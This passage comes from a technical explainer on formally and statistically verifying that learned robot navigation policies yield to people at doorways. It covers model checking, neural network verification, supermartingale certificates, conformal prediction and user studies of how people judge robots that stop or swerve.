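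Models of cooperation go further and predict that people make room for an approaching robot without being asked. These models come closest to how people move through a crowd, and Trautman and Krause proposed them as the remedy. But cooperation is also the riskiest assumption to build into a shield, for the same reason that compliant simulated pedestrians are risky in training. If the person in the corridor always steps back in the model when the robot comes within one cell, the shield permits the robot to drive at people until they have backed out. A separate rule about yielding would have to forbid this.

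It seems safer for the policy to use the cooperative model to decide when to set off, and for the shield to assume only a maximum walking speed. The robot would then edge forward at 0.25 m/s when the cooperative model predicts a gap, and stop if somebody who hasn't noticed it comes within half a metre.

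## Checking a trained policy exhaustively

A shield catches bad actions while the robot is running, but a designer may also want to know in advance whether the finished policy would ever break the rule. Test runs can't prove that it never will, because a policy that yields in 10,000 simulated encounters may cut in at the next one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers instead check every state the robot can reach in a finite model. Neural network verifiers cover every input in a chosen region, such as all laser readings with an obstacle close in front, usually for one decision at a time.

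### Computing the chance of a violation

Once the policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. If the designer has paired the MDP with the rule's automaton, as in the product used for training, a model checker can compute the chance that the chain ever reaches the "violated" state.

Suppose the robot is waiting at the threshold with its parcel, and its policy has learned to creep forward so that it can enter as soon as the person has left. Four product states are enough to describe this.

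| State | What the policy does | What can happen in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Free | drives in | 70%: the robot gets through; 30%: a person heads for the doorway first |
| Must wait | creeps forward | 5%: the robot crosses the threshold too early; 25%: the person leaves; 70%: nothing changes |
| Through | – | the run is over |
| Violated | – | the run is over |

Let f and w be the chances of an eventual violation from "free" and "must wait". They satisfy

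f = 0.3w

w = 0.05 + 0.25f + 0.7w.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.225w = 0.05, so w is 0.222 and f is 0.067. The robot breaks the rule on about one approach in 15. A policy that stands still in "must wait" never breaks the rule, because no transition then leads to "violated".

The creeping policy's result depends on how the model describes people. If a person leaves with a probability of only 10% per step, and nothing changes in 85% of steps, the robot breaks the rule on one approach in eight. The policy that stands still has a violation rate of zero in either case.

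### COOL-MC

Model checkers solve the same kind of equations for millions of states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects one of them, Storm, to neural policies. The program starts in the initial state, queries the network for its action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. It leaves out states that the policy never reaches. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

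The table shows some of their results on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the grid tasks, the robot has to avoid two obstacles.

| Task | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | never runs out of fuel |
| 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 471 steps to a collision on average |
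| 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 546 steps to a collision on average |
| 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | the check failed |

A robot that acts four times a second takes 471 steps in about two minutes, so this policy was far from safe. The obstacles evidently move, because the number of states under the policy is exactly the number of squares cubed, so the robot and both obstacles can each be in any square.

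Two people at a doorway would be a similar problem, but the state count could be much larger. The 10 × 10 grid has a million states, and adding the ten-state machine for yielding and delivery could raise that to ten million, well above the three million at which the check failed.

In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that schedules repairs for three road bridges over 20 years. The policy, a network with four layers of 512 neurons, reached 27,856 of the model's 156,579 states, and the check took less than a minute. The probability of a bridge failure was 3.55%, although the same model allowed a policy with no failures. The chance that the policy ever used up its budget was about one in a million, so observing this once in simulation would take roughly 850,000 runs on average.

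Gross also changed what the policy observed while leaving the model unchanged. When the policy always received a date in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. A designer could measure the effect of wrong labels at the doorway the same way, for example by giving the policy the label "free" in a tenth of the states where it must wait.

The method requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory of its own. The policy can read the automaton's state because that is part of the model's state. But a policy like JESSI's reads the last five laser scans, so the model would have to store all five in every state. Later versions handle policies that choose actions at random (*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2024) and several agents that take turns (Gross, *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model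 Checking*, 2025). *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even language models can serve as the policy, but the size of the modelled world remains the limit.

### Searching all inputs of a network

A neural network verifier doesn't need a list of states. It exploits the structure of the network, and a tiny policy is enough to show how. Suppose the robot has to wait, and the policy's only other input is h, the time it has waited so far as a fraction of a minute. Two neurons compute

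n₁ = max(0, 1 − h) and n₂ = max(0, h − 0.6),

and the robot enters if D = 2n₂ − n₁ − 0.1 is positive.

These neurons are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs a linear function of its inputs. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. In the first minute, n₁ is on until the last instant, so only two patterns matter.

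| n₂ | Waiting time | D | Does the robot enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | up to 36 seconds | h − 1.1 | no |
| on | 36 to 60 seconds | 3h − 2.3 | yes, after 46 seconds |

The policy breaks the rule whenever a person takes longer than 46 seconds to clear the doorway. If the simulated people always cleared it sooner, test runs would never have revealed this.

For a real network, a solver receives the same information as constraints: the permitted range of each input, the two options for each neuron, and the condition that the forbidden action has the highest score. It searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any solution is a situation in which the policy breaks the rule. If the solver proves that none exists, the policy obeys the rule throughout the region.

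Each extra neuron can double the number of patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without examining them one by one. But the problem is NP-hard, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, so any solver probably needs exponential time in the worst case.

Many newer tools calculate bounds instead. For waits of up to 36 seconds, n₁ lies between 0.4 and 1 and n₂ is 0, so D lies between −1.1 and −0.5, which proves the robot stays out. For the full minute, the same calculation gives a range from −1.1 to 0.7. That range doesn't show whether the robot always stays out, so the tool splits the minute into shorter intervals and tries again. In the benchmarks Marzari and colleagues compare, such tools handled large numbers of queries faster than exact solvers.

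Some tools also compute the whole set of inputs that lead to a violation, which here is every wait from 46 seconds to a minute. A designer can then add such waits to the training runs. Exact enumeration is slow, though. On one benchmark it took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with a small error.

### 780 policies for one small robot

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues applied a solver to policies for the Turtlebot 3, a research robot less than 20 cm tall. Each policy received distance readings from seven laser beams spaced 30° apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. It had two layers of 16 ReLU neurons and chose between driving 5 cm forward and turning 30° left or right.

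They trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms, keeping only policies that reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes. The solver then checked six properties of each policy. The three collision properties forbid the robot from driving forward when an obstacle is less than 18.5 cm away in one direction (straight ahead, 30° left or 30° right) and the other six beams are clear. The three loop properties forbid it from turning on the spot forever, either by alternating between left and right or by going in full circles. The table shows how many of the 260 policies violated each property.

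| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Endless left and right turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left circles | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Endless right circles | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on the physical robot. They also tried a search that needs less computation and follows the network's gradients towards inputs that violate a property. It found 1,421 collision violations, compared with 2,126 for the solver, and it cannot prove that a property holds.

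A policy fails if the solver finds even one bad combination of readings, however rarely it occurs, and that combination may be one that no real room would produce. These numbers therefore don't mean that 96% of the policies were dangerous in ordinary use.

The check was also lenient, because it counted a collision only if the policy scored "forward" above the other actions by a wide margin. In three quarters of sampled decisions, the gap between the best and second-best action was smaller than that margin. The two policies that passed might therefore still drive into an obstacle when the scores are closer. One of them might drive forward with an obstacle 42 cm ahead, while the other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 88 cm.

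### What later tools can handle

Verification tools have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 benchmarks with shared file formats. But robot policies still have to be small. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, limited their policy's hidden layers to 26 neurons so that they could verify it. The policy reads 20 laser distances and outputs a continuous speed and turning rate.

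For each state the robot visited, the check computed guaranteed bounds on both of the policy's outputs, allowing every input to be wrong by up to 0.01. It then simulated one control interval for each of nine combinations of low, middle and high values within those bounds, and counted the state as safe if none caused a collision. This took 2.5 seconds per state. The arena contained eight cylinders and no people. Training penalised the worst episodes especially heavily.

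| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States counted as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

He and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the safety margins carry over to the real robot. But collisions became almost five times as frequent while the share of safe states stayed the same. The share is a poor guide to collisions, since even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of states counted as safe. He and colleagues state that they prove only the output bounds, and that their collision check does not prove safety over a whole run.

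*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar limitation. It checks a navigation policy with continuous speeds against constraints that relate speed to distance from an obstacle, but notes that these constraints don't guarantee absolute safety.

### Rules that cover many decisions

A solver can check a sequence of decisions by using one copy of the network for each step, with constraints that link the inputs of each copy to the action of the previous one. Amir and colleagues kept these constraints simple by matching the robot's turns to the spacing of its laser beams. After a right turn, each beam points where its neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new. Driving forward changes all the readings in ways that depend on the room, which is why their loops consist only of turns.

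The cost rises steeply with the number of steps.

| Steps | ReLU neurons | On-off patterns | Usual solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | seconds |
| 2 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | minutes |
| 12 | 384 | 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ | hours |

Nearly 30% of the 12-step queries hit the 12-hour time limit. At four steps per second, 12 steps cover three seconds, and a robot may have to wait at a door for much longer.

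Calculating bounds step by step is faster, but the errors accumulate. If each step makes the bounds another 5% too wide, after a 15-second wait they are almost 19 times too wide and probably include a collision that can't happen. Marzari and colleagues also point out that checks over many steps still have no standard benchmarks.

For the yielding rule, the automaton makes most of this unnecessary. If the policy receives the waiting flag as an input, the designer can set the flag to "must wait", let all the other inputs vary, and search for a combination that makes the robot drive over the threshold. This takes one copy of the network, however long the wait. The region of inputs has to start far enough from the threshold for the robot to brake. The search may find situations that never occur while the flag is on, so a reported violation may not be real. A proof that there are no violations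 still covers every possible wait.

The same approach can't show that the robot ever delivers the parcel, because delivery depends on many decisions. It also fails if the policy keeps its own memory instead of reading a flag. The verifier then has to consider every memory state that some history could produce, and nobody has an efficient way to describe that set exactly. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the share of violations instead. For policies with memory, it estimated violation rates of about 1% in a 4 × 4 grid and 13% in an 8 × 8 grid within milliseconds. An earlier method took more than 18 minutes on the larger grid.

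### Certificate functions

A certificate function can prove a bound on the chance that a run of any length breaks a rule, even when positions are continuous and no program can list the states. It assigns a number V to each product state. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in "violated", and must not rise on average when the policy takes its next step, which makes it a supermartingale. The chance of a violation is then at most V's starting value, because every run that breaks the rule ends with a value of at least 1, and the average can't exceed the starting value.

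For the creeping robot, the designer might guess V = 0.1 for "free", 0.3 for "must wait", 0 for "through" and 1 for "violated". The average after one step is

from "free": 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is below 0.1

from "must wait": 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.285, which is below 0.3.

The guess therefore proves that the robot breaks the rule on at most 10% of approaches. The true figure is 6.7%, so the bound is loose, but checking it required looking only one step ahead from each state.

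Proving liveness requires a different function, such as one that falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average until the robot delivers. The yielding robot has no such function if the model lets a person stand in the doorway forever.

Recent theory extends certificates from simple safety rules to temporal logic. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) concern certificates that bound probabilities. The second paper covers omega-regular rules, a class that includes everything LTL can express. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns completeness, meaning that a suitable certificate exists whenever the rule holds.

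*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) links these certificates to reinforcement learning, which already estimates value functions. In the doorway model, for example, the exact chances of a violation, 0.067 and 0.222, are the values of the two states if a violation gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0 and nothing is discounted. These values also form the tightest possible certificate.

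Nobody can guess V by hand for a robot among people, so designers may train a second neural network to represent it. A verifier then has to check the conditions on V over the entire state space. Marzari and colleagues observe that this moves the difficulty of verification to another network instead of removing it. Computing the average of V after a step also requires probabilities for what people do next.

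### Which people the proofs include

The proofs differ in the sensors, surroundings and movements that their models describe.

| Work | Sensors | Surroundings | Robot's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, grid tasks | exact positions | two moving obstacles with known probabilities | from square to square, with some slipping |
| Amir and colleagues | any distance within the range of each beam | stationary obstacles | exact steps of 5 cm and turns of 30° |
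| He and colleagues | errors of up to 0.01 per input | eight stationary cylinders | a simplified model of a wheeled robot |

None of the three models covers a laser that fails to detect a glass door or a labelling function that misses an approaching person.

Amir and colleagues leave moving objects to future work, and other studies include very few. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated vehicle avoids one other agent, which stands still, ignores the vehicle or follows a programmed avoidance method. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) checks an agent against moving adversaries. With the best of three defences, the average collision rate in simulation fell to zero, but the exhaustive check still found three of the four scenarios unsafe. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems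 with Learned Policies* (2024) computes the relative positions from which agents could collide, but all the agents follow learned policies and none is a person.

No published study seems to have exhaustively checked a policy against a yielding rule in a model with moving pedestrians. The closest example is probably COOL-MC's robot with two obstacles that move from square to square on a grid of at most 121 squares.

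## Statistical guarantees from recorded pedestrian movement

Exhaustive checking needs a model of how people move, and nobody has an accurate one for a crowd. Statistical methods use samples instead. A designer can count how often a finished robot breaks the rule, or measure how wrong past predictions of people's paths were and keep the robot that much further from their predicted paths. Both approaches give a numerical guarantee that holds only if future encounters resemble the sampled ones.

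### Counting clean encounters

Suppose a policy breaks the yielding rule in a share p of encounters. The chance that n independent encounters are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, then n clean encounters rule out that value with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest violation rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

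| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| fewer than 1 violation in 100 | 299 |
| fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| fewer than 1 violation in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A robot that meets 100 people a day at the door needs about 300 days to collect the encounters required in the last row. If it breaks the rule once during the test, it needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

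The method works for any policy, including a large neural network with its own memory, and the people in the test react to the robot. But the result applies only to the policy that was tested, so the designer must restart the count after retraining. The result is also misleading if the designer tries many policies and keeps one that passes. A policy that breaks the rule on average once in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing the longest test. If the designer tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

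The encounters must also be independent. Thirty thousand encounters with the same fifty nurses reveal little about how visitors behave. A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but the bound then applies only to simulated pedestrians.

### From prediction errors to a safe distance

Conformal prediction uses recordings of pedestrian movement to calculate how far a robot should stay from a person's predicted position. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) applies it in four steps.

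1. Train a program on one set of recordings to predict where people will walk.
2. Run it on K other recordings and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, for example one second ahead.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the accepted failure probability and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this error C.
4. While the robot is running, draw a circle of radius C around each predicted position and keep the robot outside it.

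If the robot must also stay 0.8 m away from people, it keeps C + 0.8 m from the predicted position.

If a new encounter comes from the same source as the K recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it has rank p or lower is therefore p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ for the rank in step 3. This proof makes no assumption about how people move or how good the predictor is, though a poor predictor makes the circles larger.

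With δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 recordings to produce a finite C. With 19 recordings, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so C is the largest error. With 18, the rank is still ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the method sets C to infinity and the robot has nowhere to go.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of recordings that the designer might have collected. An unlucky set might include only people who walked predictably. With 19 recordings, the circle has a 0.9¹⁹ = 13.5% chance of holding in fewer than 90% of future encounters. To be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 95% of encounters, the designer needs 59 recordings. The calculation is the same as for clean encounters, so limiting the failure probability to 1 in 10,000 again takes about 30,000 recordings.

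### Covering a whole path

A robot that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 circles to hold. Lindemann and colleagues split the risk equally, so each circle may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that at least one fails is then at most the sum, 0.05. But a failure probability of 0.0025 requires at least 399 recordings instead of 19, and the circles become larger because the rank is higher.

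In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) avoid the split by giving each recording a single score. They divide the error for each step and person by the largest error for that step and person in the training recordings, and take the largest ratio as the score. Conformal prediction gives one limit for the score, which they multiply by each of the largest training errors to get the radii. If the limit is 0.9 and the largest training errors were 0.2 m after one step and 1.5 m after 20, the circles have radii of 0.18 m and 1.35 m.

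| What the circles cover (δ = 0.05) | Recordings if the risk is split | Recordings with one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 1 step | 19 | 19 |
| 1 person, 20 steps | 399 | 19 |
| 5 people, 20 steps | 1,999 | 19 |
| 5 people, 240 steps | 23,999 | 19 |

At four steps per second, the last row corresponds to one minute at a busy doorway. Predictions get worse with time, so without the division, the errors at the last step would determine the radius for every step. The robot would then keep 1.35 m away even from a position it can predict to within 20 cm.

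### Planners that stay outside the circles

Lindemann and colleagues use the circles in a planner based on model predictive control. At every step, the planner computes the best series of movements that keeps the robot outside the circles, carries out the first movement, and recalculates with new observations. They prove that if the planner finds a solution at every step, the robot keeps the required distance throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner may fail to find a solution at a crowded doorway, in which case the robot freezes.

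They tested the planner with δ = 0.05 in two simulated settings. A neural network predicted the paths of all the pedestrians jointly.

| | Mobile robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4, at an intersection |
| Recordings for training, calibration and testing | 2,000, 2,000 and 500 | 1,000, 1,500 and 100 |
| Length of a run | 20 steps in 2.5 seconds | 60 steps in 30 seconds |
| Result | all circles held in 498 of 500 test recordings | the car came too close in 1 of 100 runs |

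The recordings came from simulators, so neither test used the movements of real people. The mobile robot's circles held in 99.6% of cases, well above the guaranteed 95%, which suggests that they were larger than necessary. That test also set the required distance to zero for illustration, so it checked the circles but not whether the robot kept a useful distance.

For the car, Lindemann and colleagues had too few recordings to split the risk comfortably over 60 steps, so they split it over 30. Adding the risks as before, this lowers the guarantee for a full run from 95% to 90%. They also let the planner relax the distance constraint and used the smallest radius calculated for each look-ahead time. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover this test, and the evidence is the observed count of one violation in 100 runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about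 4.7%.

Their proof handles constraints that apply at each moment separately, such as a minimum distance. Under a temporal rule, earlier events can make it impossible to comply later. Yu and colleagues (journal version accepted by *Automatica* in 2025) plan for STL formulas with time limits. Their program has a yes-or-no variable for each condition at each step and counts the condition as true only if it holds for every position inside the circle. At the doorway, a person would count as having left only when their whole circle is outside. With a 0.9 m radius and a person walking at 1 m/s, a plan made in advance has the robot enter about a second later than the prediction alone would allow.

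They also weaken the assumption that a solution exists at every step. When new predictions arrive, the planner may still use an earlier circle if it is less restrictive. If the task is solvable at the start, it then remains solvable to the end with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the robot test, one simulated robot follows another for 20 seconds, avoids obstacles, and waits in a target region at the end. The test uses 2,000 recordings of the leader, with δ set to 0.15.

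| | Plan once at the start | Replan every second |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which all circles held (target 85%) | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| Runs that satisfied the task | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Average computing time per run | 0.70 s | 14.80 s |

The task succeeded more often than the circles contained the leader, because a leader outside its circle doesn't necessarily cause a violation. The follower was also supposed to stay within two metres of the leader. As printed, the formula for this condition is true at any distance, because it takes a minimum where a maximum is needed. This is probably a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, the perfect success rate doesn't show that the follower stayed within two metres. Neither this test nor a second one, on heating a hall next to two meeting rooms, included pedestrians.

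*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that searches for the earliest arrival whose confidence never falls below a set minimum. The confidence for a place at a given moment is the share of recordings whose prediction error was smaller than the distance from that place to the nearest predicted obstacle. If the minimum is 95%, and entering the doorway has a confidence of 80% now and 99% two seconds later, the robot waits.

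The failure probabilities again add up over the path. At 95% confidence per step, they reach 20 × 0.05 = 1 after 20 steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole path. A 95% guarantee for all 20 steps requires 99.75% confidence at each step. Liang and colleagues illustrate the method with individual simulated runs and report no success rates.

These three planners use learning only to predict what others will do, not to choose actions. The same circles could restrict a learned policy's actions, as a shield does. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann proposed a conformal safety filter for reinforcement learning controllers in 2023.

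### Warnings before a rule is broken

A policy that obeys the rule in 99% of runs may still break it in the current one. A predictive monitor observes the run so far and estimates whether the rest will satisfy the rule. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes two such monitors for STL formulas with time limits.

The direct monitor applies conformal prediction to robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. For each recording, it subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted robustness, and C is again the difference with the required rank. If the predicted robustness of the current run exceeds C, the monitor classifies the run as safe.

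Suppose the gap to a person must stay at least 0.3 m for the next two seconds, and C is 0.4 m. If the smallest predicted gap is 0.9 m, the predicted robustness is 0.6 m, which exceeds C, so the monitor gives the all-clear. If the smallest predicted gap is 0.6 m, the predicted robustness is 0.3 m, which is below C, so the monitor withholds the all-clear even though the predicted gaps satisfy the rule.

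The indirect monitor first draws a circle for every future step and then calculates the worst robustness possible within the circles. It is more cautious than the direct monitor and needs more data. For a two-second rule at four steps per second, splitting the risk over eight steps raises the minimum from 19 recordings to 159. However, it also shows which condition is at risk, such as the gap to the second person 1.5 seconds ahead.

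With that information, the robot could slow down for that person instead of stopping for everybody. A warning without details could trigger a fixed response, such as braking before the threshold or asking an operator for help. The warning has to come early enough for the robot to respond, so predicting half a second ahead is not enough if the robot needs a second to stop.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* tests both monitors on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. The researchers used 5,680 simulated flights for calibration and set δ to 0.05. In 100 test flights, neither monitor declared a flight safe that then broke the altitude rule. The direct monitor's error bound held in 96 of them, close to the target of 95.

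The guarantee has three limits that matter at a doorway. First, it means that at most 5% of all runs receive an all-clear and then break the rule, so if the monitor gives the all-clear in only half of the runs, up to 10% of its all-clears could be wrong. Second, it covers one check at a fixed time, so a robot that checks every quarter of a second has to divide the risk again among those checks. Third, the recordings come from runs in which the robot carries on, so the guarantee may not hold once the robot brakes in response to warnings.

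The monitors don't depend on how the robot chooses its actions, so they would work with a learned policy, although the F-16 in the test had a conventional controller. The designer would calibrate the monitors on runs of the learned policy and recalibrate them after retraining.

### When people react to the robot

The conformal guarantees assume that the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. Recordings from a quiet evening are not exchangeable with encounters during visiting hours. A more serious problem is that the robot changes how people walk.

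Lindemann et al. and Yu et al. explicitly assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect how pedestrians move. Lindemann et al. consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously enough not to change pedestrians' behaviour, and acknowledge that they ignore cases such as a robot getting too close to someone. In Yu et al.'s robot test, the assumption holds by design, because the leader doesn't react to its follower.

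The assumption fails at a doorway just when the prediction matters most. Suppose the recordings come from a policy that waits well back from the threshold. People walk straight through, and C is 0.3 m for predictions one second ahead. The designer then trains a faster policy that follows people closely through the opening. A man hears the robot behind him, stops and turns around. The prediction was based on him walking at 1.2 m/s, which would have put him 1.2 m further on after one second. The error is therefore four times the radius of the circle, and the robot is heading for the space he was predicted to leave.

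New recordings with the faster policy would give larger circles. But the larger circles would change how the robot moves, and people may react differently again.

### Allowing for the change

One response is to assume a limit on how much behaviour can change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the monitors in this way and test them on a simulated robot arm. Their method accepts several measures of change. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference ε that the change makes to the probability of any event. Their formulas then require

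K ≥ (1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε).

| Largest permitted change ε | Recordings needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | no number is enough |

Within the limit, the guarantee is not weakened, but the error bound is larger. The limit is tight. If one person in ten stops in front of the new policy and nobody did so in the recordings, ε is at least 0.1, and no finite bound is valid at δ = 0.05. The designer also has to know ε in advance and can't determine it from recordings made with the old policy.

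Adaptive methods drop the assumption about recordings and adjust the safety margin during operation. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (a paper from 2022) brought this idea to robot planning. In the version by Liang and colleagues, the planner first tests whether recent errors still resemble the recorded ones. If they don't, it multiplies a scale factor λ after every prediction by

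exp(κ(e − α)),

where e is 1 if the prediction missed by more than the current margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, and κ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, each miss raises λ by about 10% and each success lowers it by about 0.5%. One miss in 20 therefore keeps it level.

This guarantee is much weaker. Under some conditions on how misses respond to λ, the long-run average share of misses stays close to α, but any particular prediction may fail. A robot would meet a 5% target exactly if it made 95% of its predictions in corridors, where all of them held, and 5% at doorways, where all of them failed. The method also reacts only after a miss, so the first person who stops unexpectedly gets no extra room.

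Interaction-aware planners address the cause by predicting how people will respond to each movement the robot might make. Lindemann and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing planners of this kind offered no quantifiable safety guarantee. Calibrating such a guarantee would require recordings of people's responses to every movement the planner might choose, including movements no robot has yet made near people.

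For a learned policy, a simpler option is to freeze the policy and set the radius of each person's circle to, say, one metre before collecting the data. The designer then records encounters with that exact robot, so the sample includes people's reactions to it. If nobody leaves their circle in 299 independent encounters, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that someone will do so in fewer than 1% of later encounters. The claim holds until the designer retrains the policy, different people start using the door, or the regular users get used to the robot and stop making room for it.

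## Surveys, user studies and robots in public places

A guarantee that a robot obeys a rule is useful only if people care about the rule. The doorway formulas assume that people want the robot to wait for them and that 0.8 m is a sensible distance to keep. Surveys and experiments support waiting fairly well, although how the robot waits also matters. The evidence for any single distance is much weaker.

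### Stopping, slowing and swerving

Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. Participants saw overhead sketches of nine situations. About half imagined themselves as pedestrians and the rest as passengers on the cart. For six situations, they rated how safe they would feel with each of several behaviours.

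The table shows the main differences relevant to yielding. Golchoubian and colleagues report test statistics rather than average ratings, so the last column is calculated from them. The questionnaire normally uses a five-point scale.

| Situation | Safer behaviour | Less safe behaviour | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person crosses the cart's path at a right angle | stop | swerve at the same speed | 1.8 |
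| The same | slow down | swerve at the same speed | 0.8 |
| The same, but the cart goes first | signal | give no signal | 0.8 |
| The cart is behind a crowd walking the same way | follow | ask for a way through | 0.6 |
| A child is running about | stop | steer around the child | 1.4 |

When somebody crosses in front of the cart, people want it to change its speed and preferably to stop. The yielding formula requires much the same at a doorway. People also preferred the cart to follow rather than ask, and even a polite request made them feel less safe, which is a problem for designers who hope to unfreeze a robot by having it speak.

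Another answer shows a gap in the formula. In one sketch the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Participants who imagined being that pedestrian chose to step to the right more often than to keep walking. They said they would feel anxious with the cart behind them, or feared it would hit them. Those who imagined being passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian, and 11 of them wrote that it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way.

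So people may make room for a robot because it worries them. Suppose the parcel robot stops just behind a woman who is walking through the doorway, and she hurries away. "Cleared" becomes true sooner, the robot enters, and the trace satisfies the yielding rule. Training with a discounted reward would favour this behaviour. Preventing it would require another rule, about how closely the robot may follow someone.

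Golchoubian and colleagues surveyed people using drawings because they could not run trials with a real cart during the pandemic, and they doubt that every respondent managed to imagine the scene. A golf cart that can reach 15 km/h is also more threatening than most delivery robots. None of the situations varied the distance between the cart and the pedestrian, so the survey gives no basis for choosing a threshold in metres.

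### Waiting in a narrow aisle

Experiments with real robots show that people notice more than whether the robot lets them through. For *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) first watched 54 pairs of colleagues pass each other in a mock shop. In 99 of the 108 movements, the person stepped aside, kept moving forward and turned their body just before the other person passed. In the other nine, the person stopped and waited.

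They then built a robot that could do the same and tested it with 23 participants in an aisle 95 cm wide. The robot was 54 cm wide and played a shop clerk while the participants collected groceries. It always stepped aside first. After that it either stopped or kept moving, and either turned towards the participant or kept facing forward. Every participant experienced all four combinations, in varying order.

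| Compared with | Warmth | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, instead of facing forward | higher (p < 0.001) | higher (p = 0.014) |
| Moving on, instead of stopping | slightly higher (p = 0.046) | no clear difference (p = 0.85) |

A robot that stopped was therefore no more popular than one that kept going. Some participants thought the stationary robot was considerate because it let them pick up their goods, while others called it an obstacle. Some thought the moving robot seemed to be in a hurry. Turning helped even though the robot was nearly round and freed hardly any space by doing so.

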